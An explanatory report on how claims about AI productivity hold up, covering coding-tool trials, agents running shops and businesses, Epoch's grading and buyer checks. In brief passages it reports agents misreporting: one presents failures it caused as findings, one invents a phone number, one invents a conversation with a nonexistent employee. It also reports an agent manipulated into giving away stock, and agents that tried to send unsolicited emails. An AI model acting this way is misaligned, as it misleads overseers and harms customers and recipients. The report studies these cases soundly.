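Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern in records from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, but reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The number of finished work items did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also checked whether the items had become bigger and found no sign of it.

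*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and found a larger effect that shrank in the same way. The cumulative gain in saved code changes was 180% once developers had autonomous agents. But the developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* A 30% rise in releases would still be a large benefit for most companies. However, app stores gained new apps without any rise in total use, so some of the extra software may have found few users.

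A randomised trial outside software had a similar result. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company gave 400 social scientists free access to Claude Code for two months. After six months, they had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so more may follow. The control group could also use AI, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given access. The trial therefore measures the effect of a free subscription, not the effect of using AI compared with not using it. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more than those who hadn't, so a university that looked only at that comparison would have overestimated the benefit of buying everyone a licence.

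Studies disagree partly because they measure productivity differently. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity in research on coding assistants, and a typical study used five of them.

### Savings that people report

Many organisations judge AI tools by asking staff how much time they save. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for documents, emails and meetings, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a working day, less than many programmers claim to save. But the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot from the same months and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. In a few timed tasks, its staff summarised reports faster and better with Copilot but analysed a spreadsheet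 more slowly and less accurately.

Programmers and researchers report far larger effects. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers can be honest. A researcher who builds a chart page in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but if the page was not worth even two hours of work, the project has gained much less than nine hours.

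METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see published work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

The gains of 2026 may still be real, since people can overestimate a real saving as easily as they can imagine one. A survey is a cheap way to learn where staff find a tool useful, but it can't show how many people a company needs.

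### Running the trial in a company

A company can copy METR's design with its own programmers. The programmers list upcoming tasks and forecast how long each will take, and managers write down how large a saving would justify the new tool's price. The company then flips a coin for each task to decide whether the programmer can use the tool. If programmers refuse to work without AI, the company can compare the new tool with the one they already use. It should also ask them to list any tasks they keep out of the trial, so that it can at least count them, and it should track each task through review to release.

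If task times vary as much as they did in METR's 2025 trial, a company testing an AI coding tool needs about 95 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% cut in time, and about 1,100 for the same chance of detecting a 10% cut. A single team can therefore check a vendor's boldest claims within a few weeks, but most companies can't measure small gains.

Estimates of how AI tools affect developers' speed go out of date quickly. In about a year, METR's estimate went from a 19% slowdown for all 16 developers to an 18% speedup for ten of them. Selection and lower pay make that comparison less reliable, but better tools probably account for part of the change. Anyone who quotes either figure should say which models the developers were using.

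## AI agents given whole jobs

A programmer who uses a coding tool still decides what to build and checks the result. In 2025 and 2026 several organisations went further and gave AI agents whole jobs, such as running a shop or publishing an app.

An AI agent is harder to test on a whole job than on a single task. An instruction such as "make a profit" doesn't specify the steps, and there is no correct answer to compare the result with. Each step also affects later ones, so an agent that misreads a supplier's price may sell at a loss for weeks. People also respond to what the agent does, so more customers will ask for a discount once they find out that an agent running a shop gives one to anyone who asks.

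Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing it is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

To finish 90% of such jobs, the agent would have to get about 99.5% of its steps right. But this simple model assumes that nobody ever repairs a mistake. Let c be the share of its mistakes that the agent notices and fixes in time. The chance becomes

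$$(1 - 0.05(1 - c))^{20}$$

which is 82% if c is 0.8. The model also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly. An agent that fails every step on 5% of jobs and no steps on the rest gets 95% of its steps right too, but it finishes 95% of the jobs. A buyer therefore can't work out from the success rate on single steps how often an agent will finish a job. Somebody has to give it the job and see.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

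For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

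The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods and refused requests for dangerous ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. Staff talked it into handing out discount codes and even free goods. Its biggest loss came from tungsten cubes, which it priced without checking what they cost. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes, but resumed them within days.

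The oddest episode began on 31 March, when the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

A language model with a search tool can easily look up the price of a metal cube, and the agent would probably have passed a test that asked it to. In the shop, where nobody asked it to look up prices, it often quoted one without checking.

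A follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent also got software for tracking customers and orders, and could always see what it had paid for each item. By December, few weeks ended in a loss. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product.

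A second AI agent, installed as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. A company that plans to have one copy of a model supervise another should expect the same problem. Both agents were also ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

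Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions between the phases, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much each change helped. The staff who used the shop had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. *Wall Street Journal* reporters later manipulated the system into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop's profits therefore depended partly on how hard customers tried to get discounts or free goods.

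AI agents had done better in simulation. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account, says that in May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline on the company's simulated vending business. Three months later, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from its staff. Anthropic's shop ran on other Claude models, so the comparison isn't direct, but a buyer who had seen only the simulation would have expected too much.

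### A store, a café and 15 websites

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a retail space in San Francisco on a three-year lease. Luna had to open a store for less than $100,000 and make a profit. SFist (2026) reports that Luna got the store ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. By September $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and the store was earning much less than the model cost to run.

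Andon Labs also handed an agent a café in Stockholm. The agent advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks after the opening, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Some of the first customers may have come for the novelty.

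These losses are only weak evidence that the agents managed badly. Rent and wages were high, and the founders had said they didn't expect the San Francisco store to make much money. Many new shops with human managers also lose money in their first months. A fair test would need a baseline, such as a similar store with a human manager and the same budget, and Andon Labs did not have one.

It is also unclear how much of the managing the agent did. In August 2026, news sites reported that Luna had fired a worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that the agent had forgotten the policy it wrote. But according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), the agent only recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. A clerk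 at the store told a reporter that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager".

Andon Labs then ruled out all human help. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

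The ranking rewards caution more than business skill. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page lists a $177 loss for a business that made four sales and an $18 loss for one that made none. An agent that did nothing would probably have beaten all three models. Few human founders would have made a profit in 77 hours either.

### Marking AI like an employee

Epoch AI took another approach and graded models on its own work, using the standards it applies to its staff. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing the requirements for good work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged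 65%.

A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The contrast with single benchmarks is even greater. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On one of Epoch's tasks, the same model had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The task required the model to design the experiment and notice that its own design had caused the failures, whereas a mathematics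 problem comes already set up.

Other faults also came from poor judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check its own work would not have caught these faults.

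A score of 65% doesn't mean that the model saves 65% of the work, because it may have met the easier requirements, and someone still has to find and fix the rest. The scores can also make AI look less useful than it is. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If all the tasks counted equally, adding this one as a twelfth with full marks would raise an average of 65% to about 68%. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will keep failing parts of the test, however much of the job they take over.

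Human work might not score 100% either; maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches. In November, two of the Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest Claude model is close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that computer work is only part of most jobs. Epoch's results fit that view fairly well, since models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

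### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. At its launch in 2025, the best agent automated six of them (2.5%) and GPT-5 automated four (1.7%). These figures come from a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues. According to the same comment, 45.6% of the failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

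The 2.5% is much lower than Epoch's 65% partly because the two tests are scored differently. The Index counts finished projects, while Epoch's rubric gives credit for each requirement met. An agent that met 65% of the requirements on every project would score 65% on the rubric and 0% on the Index. The share of finished projects is more useful to a client who wants to hand over the work completely, and the rubric score is more useful to one who has an expert ready to finish it. The launch scores also come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what late-2026 models could do.

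### What makes an evaluation open-world

The office shop is one of the open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed. They classify a test by its overall pattern on five dimensions rather than by any single dimension.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A closed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, with many steps that depend on one another |
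| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | None once the test starts | Allowed when the obstacle has nothing to do with the ability being tested |
| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close reading of the agent's logs |

They also started a project called CRUX to run such tests regularly. In the first test, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms.

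An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it 10 days later.

People had to step in five times. Four interventions were unavoidable because Apple's rules or the team's safeguards required a person, or the software running the agent had crashed. The fifth came when the agent could not find login details it had been given earlier. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent found a stored key that let it continue without logging in. Under the simple 20-step model, losing the login would have ended the job, but here the agent recovered after one hint.

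The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

A benchmark could easily have missed the agent's ability to publish an app, because the run would have failed with nobody there to restart the software or approve a security prompt. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before they made it public, because spammers could use agents to submit apps in large numbers. Setting up the accounts and equipment took about eight hours of work, but a spammer would need to do that only once.

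The logs also showed failures that a record of success alone would not have shown. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for help. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing and its App Store screenshots had obvious formatting errors.

### One success and several helpers

One published app is weak evidence of reliability. By the formula given earlier for chatbot tests, an agent that succeeds on its only try could still fail up to 95% of the time. For the same reason, a few runs can't show which of two models is better. The team did two practice runs, but both stopped before the app reached Apple.

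Credit is also hard to divide between the agent and the people who help it. Kapoor and colleagues count the software crash as an equipment fault, which they admit is a judgement call. They had also told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they acknowledge this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Nobody can exactly repeat a test that depends on the live internet, and a later agent may find descriptions of earlier attempts there. Experts need a lot of time to judge the results, and the logs can be so long that even a careful reader will miss things.

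Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations, which can reduce these problems but not remove them.

1. State which ability the test measures and what a success would show. When Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, it could handle the Linux operating system's core. Enthusiasts compared it with what agents could do before, while critics compared it with professional compilers.
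2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did so.
3. Study the logs and publish them, so that outsiders can check the conclusions.
4. Monitor the agent while it works. In AI Village, a long-running experiment with groups of agents, the agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
5. Do practice runs to find faults in the setup.
6. Report the cost along with the result.

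Most of the tests surveyed fell short on at least one of these points. For instance, Anthropic's shop reports did not include the cost of running the models.

A company considering giving an agent a whole job can follow the same advice, with two additions. It should have an experienced employee do the same job with the same budget, to provide the baseline that the San Francisco store lacked. It should also count every hour that staff spend helping the agent. Suppose an agent does a $2,000 job for $200, but an employee who costs $60 an hour spends 25 hours correcting its work. The total is $1,700, so the company saves 15% instead of the 90% it would appear to save if it ignored the employee's time.

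## What the cases share, where they differ and which check to run first

The table below compares the ten cases. If a case involved several products, its row describes only one. The time runs from the launch, or from the first public claim, to the first published evidence of a gap.

| Case | Claim | Evidence offered | What the evidence left out | Check that exposed the gap | Time to exposure | What happened later |
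|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Computers would soon translate in important fields | A demonstration with 250 dictionary items | Text the developers had not chosen | Blind ratings, plus costs and delays | 12 years | New methods made it widely useful decades later |
| Watson for Oncology | Watson could recommend cancer treatments | Agreement with tumour boards | Whether patients did better | Studies at other hospitals, then reporters' investigations | About 6½ years | IBM shelved it |
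| Epic sepsis alert | The alert would catch sepsis early | Epic's own accuracy figures | Other hospitals, and whether doctors had already acted | External validation | 3 years | Version 2 did better, but most alerts were still false |
| COMPAS | Software could estimate who would reoffend | A score built from 137 questions | Whether a short formula would do as well | Comparison with a two-variable formula | 20 years | Courts still use it |
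| Self-driving cars | Cars would drive themselves within a few years | Videos and counts of driver takeovers | Rare dangers and unfamiliar roads | Missed deadlines, then crash rates | 1 to 5 years | Driverless taxis serve parts of some cities |
| New York's MyCity chatbot | Businesses would get trusted answers | The 2,000 official web pages behind it | Whether the answers were right | Questions with known answers | 5 months | The city took it down |
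| Medical chatbots | Chatbots could help people decide what to do about symptoms | The models' own test scores | What people type and how they use the reply | Randomised trial with the public | About 2 years | Better design helped, but risky answers persist |
| SWE-bench Verified | High scores meant that coding products were ready for business | The share of 500 tasks passed | Faulty tests, leaks and code quality | Benchmark audit | 18 months | OpenAI dropped it, while coding ability kept growing |
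| AI coding tools | Programmers would finish sooner | Forecasts and a trial on one small task | Time spent prompting, checking and fixing | Randomised trial | About a year | Newer tools probably save many programmers time |
| AI agents | An agent could run a small business | Profits in a simulation | Customers who bargain, and real costs | Open-world evaluation | 3 months | Results improved in one shop, but newer businesses lost money |

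Most of this evidence was genuine, but it usually left out some part of the buyer's own situation, such as a different hospital, a customer who asks for a discount or a patient who forgets to say where the pain is. COMPAS is an exception, because its evidence lacked a comparison that anyone could have made with the court records and a spreadsheet.

The delays in the table get shorter, from 12 or 20 years to a few months, partly because a product launched in 2025 whose faults take 12 years to find can't appear there yet. Access also affected the delays. Reporters could question New York's chatbot from their desks, whereas anyone testing COMPAS needed two years of arrest records for each defendant.

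Outsiders usually found the gap, though OpenAI discredited a benchmark it had helped to create and Anthropic published its own shop's losses.

The technologies turned out very differently. Machine translation needed a new method, the sepsis alert needed local training, and driverless taxis needed a smaller territory than the companies had promised. Forecasts of people's lives have improved least, probably because some useful information, such as next year's layoffs, doesn't exist at the time of the forecast. The trial result for coding tools went out of date almost as quickly as the claims it had tested.

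### Did 95% of AI pilots fail?

Ten cases chosen because something went wrong can't show how often AI products disappoint their buyers. The best-known figure for that comes from a weak survey, although surveys seem a better source than these cases.

In August 2025 shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies fell sharply. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, linked the fall to that report and to a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a bubble in AI start-ups. For the report, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They give these shares of organisations:

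| | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% is every organisation except the 5% in the bottom right-hand corner, so it includes the 80% that had never tried a task-specific tool. Wiblin (2026) points out that, on the same figures, a quarter of the organisations that piloted such a tool succeeded. Challapally and colleagues themselves mistakenly called 95% the "failure rate" for these tools. They also wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return", although by their own count 40% had successfully implemented a general-purpose chatbot.

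The corrected figure is not much more reliable. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, 5% is two or three organisations out of about ten that ran pilots. Three successes in ten pilots are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%.

Challapally and colleagues also define success in two ways. The first definition requires users or executives to have said that a project had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The second, in the appendix, requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and they say they measured returns six months after the pilot. Wiblin objects that a project that breaks even, or that will pay off next year, counts as a failure. That is fair, but a favourable remark from an executive is also easy to get, and it can be wrong. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial, for example, would have reported a time saving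 that didn't exist. Wiblin therefore goes too far in concluding that a quarter of custom tools "rapidly turn a profit".

The advice on whether to buy or build is no more reliable. Challapally and colleagues report that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33%. The overall rate should fall between those two, but their other figures imply 25%, so they must have counted something different. Kahn then reported that in-house projects succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchased ones, which would make the in-house rate about 22%.

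The four authors and reviewers belong to or work with Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for AI agents. They conclude that current tools fail mainly because they don't learn from use, and they name NANDA as part of the solution. Kahn saw no sign that they had skewed the results. But the people they surveyed ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common barrier, and a better agent framework would not necessarily remove it.

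Kahn also cites a 2023 Capgemini finding that 88% of AI pilots never reached production and a 2025 S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. A pilot can fail to reach production without anyone formally abandoning it, so these figures don't measure the same thing either.

### Did 74% of firms withdraw a customer service agent?

In May 2026 Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure to businesses, announced that 74% of large enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI customer communications agent because of a "governance failure" (Sinch, 2026). The sample was much bigger than NANDA's, with 2,527 senior managers in ten countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees (Sinch, *About “The AI Production Paradox” research*, 2026). An independent panel company recruited them, and Sinch says it did not direct the findings.

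The survey screened out organisations that were neither using nor planning to use AI for customer communications, so it may have missed companies that had tried an agent and given up for good. The 74% also seems to exclude companies that had not yet deployed an agent, because Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox*, a brochure on the results, applies it to enterprises that had deployed such AI. If it does exclude them, then since 62% of the companies surveyed had agents running, about 46% of all those surveyed had withdrawn one, or slightly more if some no longer had any running.

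One withdrawal was enough to count. A bank that paused one of its 12 agents for an afternoon and a shop that scrapped its only agent would both be in the 74%. Suppose every company has run six agents and each agent has a 20% chance of being withdrawn at some point. The share of companies with at least one withdrawal is

$$1 - 0.8^6 \approx 74\%$$

even though 80% of the agents have never had a problem serious enough to stop them. Most companies don't seem to have lost faith in the technology, since 98% were increasing their spending on it.

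Among companies with the most mature safeguards, the rate was 81%. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which finds failures that others miss. That may be right, but these companies may also have run more agents for longer, or improved their safeguards *after* a failure. The rate was 63% in North America and 83% in the Asia-Pacific edition of Sinch's brochure. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from the agents and how much from managers' willingness to admit a failure.

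Sinch also reports that satisfaction with communications infrastructure was the strongest predictor of successful deployment. Sinch sells such infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Managers may also be happier with their supplier because their agents work well.

The reasons for withdrawal are more useful to a buyer than the total. According to Customer Experience Dive, nearly a third of organisations named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, 22% named invented answers or risk to the brand, and 16% could not diagnose the problem. A company can check for the first two before launch and prepare for the third by keeping detailed logs.

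### Why a list of failures can't give a rate

Neither survey measured overpromising. A pilot can fail even if the vendor described the product honestly, and a company can keep a product that does half of what the vendor promised. To measure how often vendors overpromise, researchers would need to record the vendors' claims before launch and then compare them with the results of every deployment, including the successful ones.

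Lists of failures, such as the 283 incidents that Raji and colleagues sorted, can't establish a failure rate because they don't include the total number of deployments. The same list of 28 failures could come from 56 deployments, a failure rate of 50%, or from 28,000, a rate of 0.1%. Such lists also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Journalists and researchers are more likely to notice a wrongly denied benefit, which may lead to a lawsuit, than a mediocre meeting summary.

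A list can still show what to look for. Mondal and Bhardwaj name the three types of failure they found:

- Proxy displacement, or measuring the wrong thing: one American health programme's software targeted cost instead of patients' need for care.
- Temporal collapse, or mistaking the AI's help for skill: students may hand in better assignments with a chatbot and then do no better in an exam without it.
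- Distributional concealment, or trusting a good average: the same health programme's software enrolled too few Black patients.

The collection is uneven. It reports 28 cases in its abstract, 25 in its text and 24 above the table that lists them. One entry's claim that AI summaries plausibly harm memory is an inference from experiments published in 2006 and 2011, long before today's chatbots.

The first and third types fit several of the ten cases well. Watson's agreement rates were a convenient substitute for patients' results, and the sepsis alert's accuracy differed widely between hospitals, which the average didn't show. None of the ten cases clearly shows temporal collapse, and the clinical officers in Nairobi seem to have learned from their tool's warnings. The three types don't cover some ordinary problems, such as a missed deadline or a program that can't connect to a hospital's records.

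### People who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He concludes that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

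Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but they reached 94% by September. Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

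Todd blames part of this error on misreading benchmark scores. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and a similar step from 10% takes it to 20%. Forecasters who add two points each time will predict 12%, which is far too low.

Some forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 with an actual score of 40.7%. The same group's forecast was 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and they cover a period of unusually fast progress. Scoring forecasts about self-driving cars in 2021 would have led to the opposite conclusion, that forecasters overestimate progress.

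Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and they were right. People can therefore underestimate what AI models will be able to do while overestimating what a particular product will do for a company this year. High revenue doesn't show that a product will help the companies that buy it, because customers also paid for Watson.

Research papers can also lead people to underestimate AI by testing old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to sort 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used Epoch AI's index of capabilities to compare the best model in each paper with the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude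 Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

Just over half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a small, cheap model with reasoning switched off.

The true gap may be smaller than 10.45 points. Most papers did not say when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may have been more careful in other ways, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Nobody repeated the tests with newer models, so the audit doesn't show how many conclusions would change. An older model can also be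 the right one to test if a hospital is about to buy a product that runs on it.

### Seven checks, from cheap to costly

A buyer can guard against both errors by starting with checks that take an afternoon and paying for expensive ones only if the product passes. The program from the first example, which sorts tenants' letters for a housing office, shows how this works.

1. Write the claim as a measurable statement. "Identifies urgent repairs with 95% accuracy" could become "of next month's letters that two clerks independently mark urgent, the program flags at least 95%, and it flags no more than 10% of the others". Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend registering the outcomes, comparison, timeline and subgroups before deployment, so that nobody can choose an easier measure later.
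2. Compare the program with a baseline. The office can search its old letters for words such as "gas", "leak" and "heating" and see how many urgent ones it finds. If the search does as well as the program, the office can stop there.
3. Audit the test behind the vendor's figure. Someone who knows the work should read a random sample of the items, including ones the program got right, and check the answers. The buyer should also ask who chose the items, which cases the vendor dropped and whether the model could have seen the answers in training.
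4. Run the program silently on local cases. It sorts new letters for a few weeks while the clerks work as usual without seeing its output.
5. Test it with the people who will use it. Clerks sort the same set of letters, with half of them randomly chosen to see the program's labels. This shows whether they notice its mistakes or start to trust it too much.
6. Run a field trial. The office randomly assigns teams or weeks to work with or without the program, then measures how long tenants wait for urgent repairs and how many hours the staff work.
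7. Monitor the program after launch, with a written rule for when to switch it off.

Running the checks in this order can save a lot of money. Suppose an agency is considering eight products and a field trial costs $100,000 per product. Trials of all eight would cost $800,000. If the first three checks together cost $5,000 per product and rule out six products, the agency spends $40,000 on the checks and $200,000 on two trials, for a total of $240,000.

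Some products need a different sequence of checks. A company can't run a coding assistant silently, because the assistant does nothing until a programmer uses it, so the company would skip the fourth check. A tool that drafts emails for one careful person may need only the first two checks. For a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, testers should continue to the more demanding checks even after a model fails a simple one, because a simple test can understate what the model can do.

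A buyer should also keep the test cases from a product that fails. Rerunning them on next year's model takes little effort and keeps the buyer from rejecting a technology because of an old result.

Mondal and Bhardwaj consider monitoring essential but point out that it detects harm only after the product is in use, so it can't replace checks made before release.

### How many cases a field trial needs

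Suppose clinicians make an error in 20% of cases and a hospital hopes an AI tool will cut this to 16%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (the power) and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level). With p₁ and p₂ as the two error rates, the number of cases needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.2944}{0.0016} \approx 1{,}440$$

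The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. Detecting a smaller improvement requires far more cases. For a fall from 20% to 18%, the hospital would need about 6,000 cases in each group.

The formula assumes that every case is independent. If the hospital assigns the tool to clinicians, it isn't, because one careless clinician can be responsible for many errors. The required number grows by the factor

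$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where m is the number of cases per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between clinicians. With 50 cases per clinician and a ρ of 0.02, D is 1.98. The hospital therefore needs about 2,850 cases in each group, from 57 clinicians. The same applies if an agency assigns a tool to whole offices. Doubling the simple figure is a reasonable first guess, but a statistician should calculate ρ from past records.

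With a ρ of 0.02, the hospital needs at least 29 clinicians in each group (1,440 × 0.02 = 28.8) to reach 80% power, no matter how many cases each one handles. A trial with ten clinicians per group can't reach 80% power by collecting more cases from them.

The hospital could instead have each clinician work some weeks with the tool and some without it, in random order. This removes most of the penalty, because it compares clinicians with themselves. However, if clinicians carry what they learn from the tool into the weeks without it, the trial will understate the benefit.

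### A rule for switching it off

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes monitoring deployed AI statistically, with auditors repeatedly estimating the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. That limit has to be set first, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias because its rate of false alarms was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated, meaning that a given score implied about the same chance of reoffending for each group. The two sides reached opposite verdicts because they used different definitions of fairness.

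Suppose an office accepts wrong answers from its chatbot up to 5% of the time, and a specialist checks 100 random answers each month. The office might decide to switch the chatbot off if 10 or more are wrong, because a chatbot with a true error rate of 5% has only a 2.8% chance of reaching that limit in a given month. But over 12 monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 29%. Raising the limit to 12 wrong answers cuts that yearly chance to about 5%. If the error rate jumped to 15%, the office would still have an 84% chance of catching it at the next check.

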